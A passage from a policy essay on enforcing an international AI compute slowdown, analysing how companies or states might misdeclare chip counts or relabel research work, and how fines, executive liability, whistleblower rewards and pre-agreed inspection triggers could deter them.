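When a cap limits the share of chips used for capabilities research, a company can gain by declaring chips it doesn't have, rather than by hiding chips as in the examples so far. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 for capabilities research. That is 30%, well above a 20% cap. If it claims to have 150,000 chips, the same 30,000 are exactly 20% of the declared total, so it appears to comply.

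It could reach 20% in other ways too:

| Lie | Declared research chips | Declared total | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent 50,000 chips | 30,000 | 150,000 | Counting the chips |
| Hide 12,500 research chips | 17,500 | 87,500 | Finding the hidden site |
| Relabel 10,000 research chips as customer work | 20,000 | 100,000 | Auditing the work |

Inventing chips is the easiest of these to expose. One in three entries on the inflated list is false, so inspectors who ask to see the chips for ten random entries have a 98% chance of picking at least one that doesn't exist. A careful company would instead inflate its total with real hardware, such as broken chips or chips it rents to a tenant who also declares them. It could also choose a conversion ratio that gives a high figure for the chips it uses for customers.

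Most companies would probably relabel their work, since that requires the smallest change and leaves the chip count correct. A penalty for miscounting chips wouldn't deter relabeling. The law would also have to punish false descriptions of work, although these are harder to prove.

Countries have reasons to exaggerate too. If an agreement required each country to switch off half the chips it declared, a country with 1 million could declare 1.5 million and keep 750,000 running by counting the 500,000 nonexistent chips among those switched off. Under a fixed national limit, it would understate its stock instead.

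Negotiators can use these opposite incentives by basing both a company's research allowance and its inspection fee on the total it declares, so that every nonexistent chip it declares raises its fee. The fee has to be large enough to deter companies from inventing chips but small enough not to encourage them to hide real ones.

### Penalties for firms and executives

A government can punish a company far more reliably than it can punish another government, because it has courts, can seize records and doesn't need a coalition. It can also raise the chance of detection by sending inspectors to work inside the company. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who can question staff and examine hardware could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run.

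Fines under current laws vary widely. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither law enforces a slowdown, but their fines illustrate how the size of a penalty affects deterrence. If a company relabelled 10,000 chips for a year, and equivalent computing power rented for $2 per chip-hour, the lie would be worth about $175 million. With a $1 million fine, the chance of detection would have to be 99.4% to deter it. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, a 3% fine would be $600 million, and the required chance would fall to about 23%.

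The person who signs a false declaration personally risks prison. Knowingly making an important false statement to the US federal government is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. If an executive expects a $2 million bonus from the lie and would pay $50 million to avoid prison and disgrace, any chance of conviction above 4% is enough to deter him. Personal penalties can therefore deter a false declaration even when the company would profit from it.

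Prosecutors have to prove that the executive knew the statement was false, which gives executives a reason not to ask questions. The law could close this gap by requiring executives to certify that they had searched for undeclared chips and checked how staff classified the work. A false certificate would be a separate offence.

Companies also tend to deal with misconduct quietly. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) points out that they have an incentive to contain cases and play them down, even when the law requires them to tell the authorities. An internal report lets a company check an allegation before it causes harm. But if employees can only report undeclared chips to their managers, the regulator may never hear about them.

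Rewarding people who report a false declaration to the regulator would make it harder to keep secret. If an informant received 10% of a $600 million fine, the reward would be $60 million, more than most engineers could earn by keeping quiet. Because the reward is a share of the fine, a heavier fine would also give informants a stronger reason to expose the lie.

The threat of prosecution or of an informant won't deter a company from lying if its government wants it to lie. A state that runs a covert project through a private company won't prosecute the company's executives, and it may prosecute the informant. An agreement could require each member to make false declarations a crime under its own law, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for forbidden weapons work. This would do little to restrain a dishonest government, though it would help an honest one control its companies.

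### Who judges the evidence

Penalties work only if officials recognise a violation, and the evidence will often be ambiguous. They may have to decide, for example, whether 60,000 missing chips are a bookkeeping error or the start of a covert project. A regulator may be too close to the companies it oversees, and a president who negotiated the agreement may not want to admit that it has failed. Incentives can deter deliberate cheating without stopping officials from dismissing signs of a violation.

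The debate over Soviet compliance with arms treaties shows how badly such disputes can go. According to Roberts, people at one extreme in Washington saw cheating as inevitable and arms control as a delusion, while those at the other dismissed reports of violations as attempts to wreck the treaties. Senator Wallop, a Republican critic of arms control, wanted to discuss the military balance and complained of "quibbling over technical and legalistic trivia". The Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union and its allies had used chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, but it failed to convince many American allies, who then trusted American evidence less.

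If deterrence works perfectly, nobody cheats and every alarm is false. After ten years of false alarms, officials would have good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and a patient violator could wait until then to cheat.

Each uncertain stage of enforcement also lowers the chance of a penalty. Suppose inspectors have a 60% chance of finding evidence of a lie, an 80% chance of finding it in time, and a 70% chance of convincing their government that the evidence is real, and the government then has a 60% chance of carrying out the penalty. The chance that the liar is penalized is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 20%. That barely deters a lie with a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, and is far too low to deter one with a gain of 100.

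The parties can leave less to judgement by agreeing on responses beforehand. For example, they could agree that a gap of 10,000 chips automatically leads to a visit within three days, and that refusing the visit stops chip deliveries. Neither step would require either side to accuse the other of lying. A technical panel could establish the facts before political leaders discussed penalties, and publish its reasons so that outsiders could see whether it treated both countries alike.

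A violator that knows the threshold for automatic responses can hide 9,000 chips at a time without triggering one. Inspectors would still need to make random visits that don't depend on an alarm.
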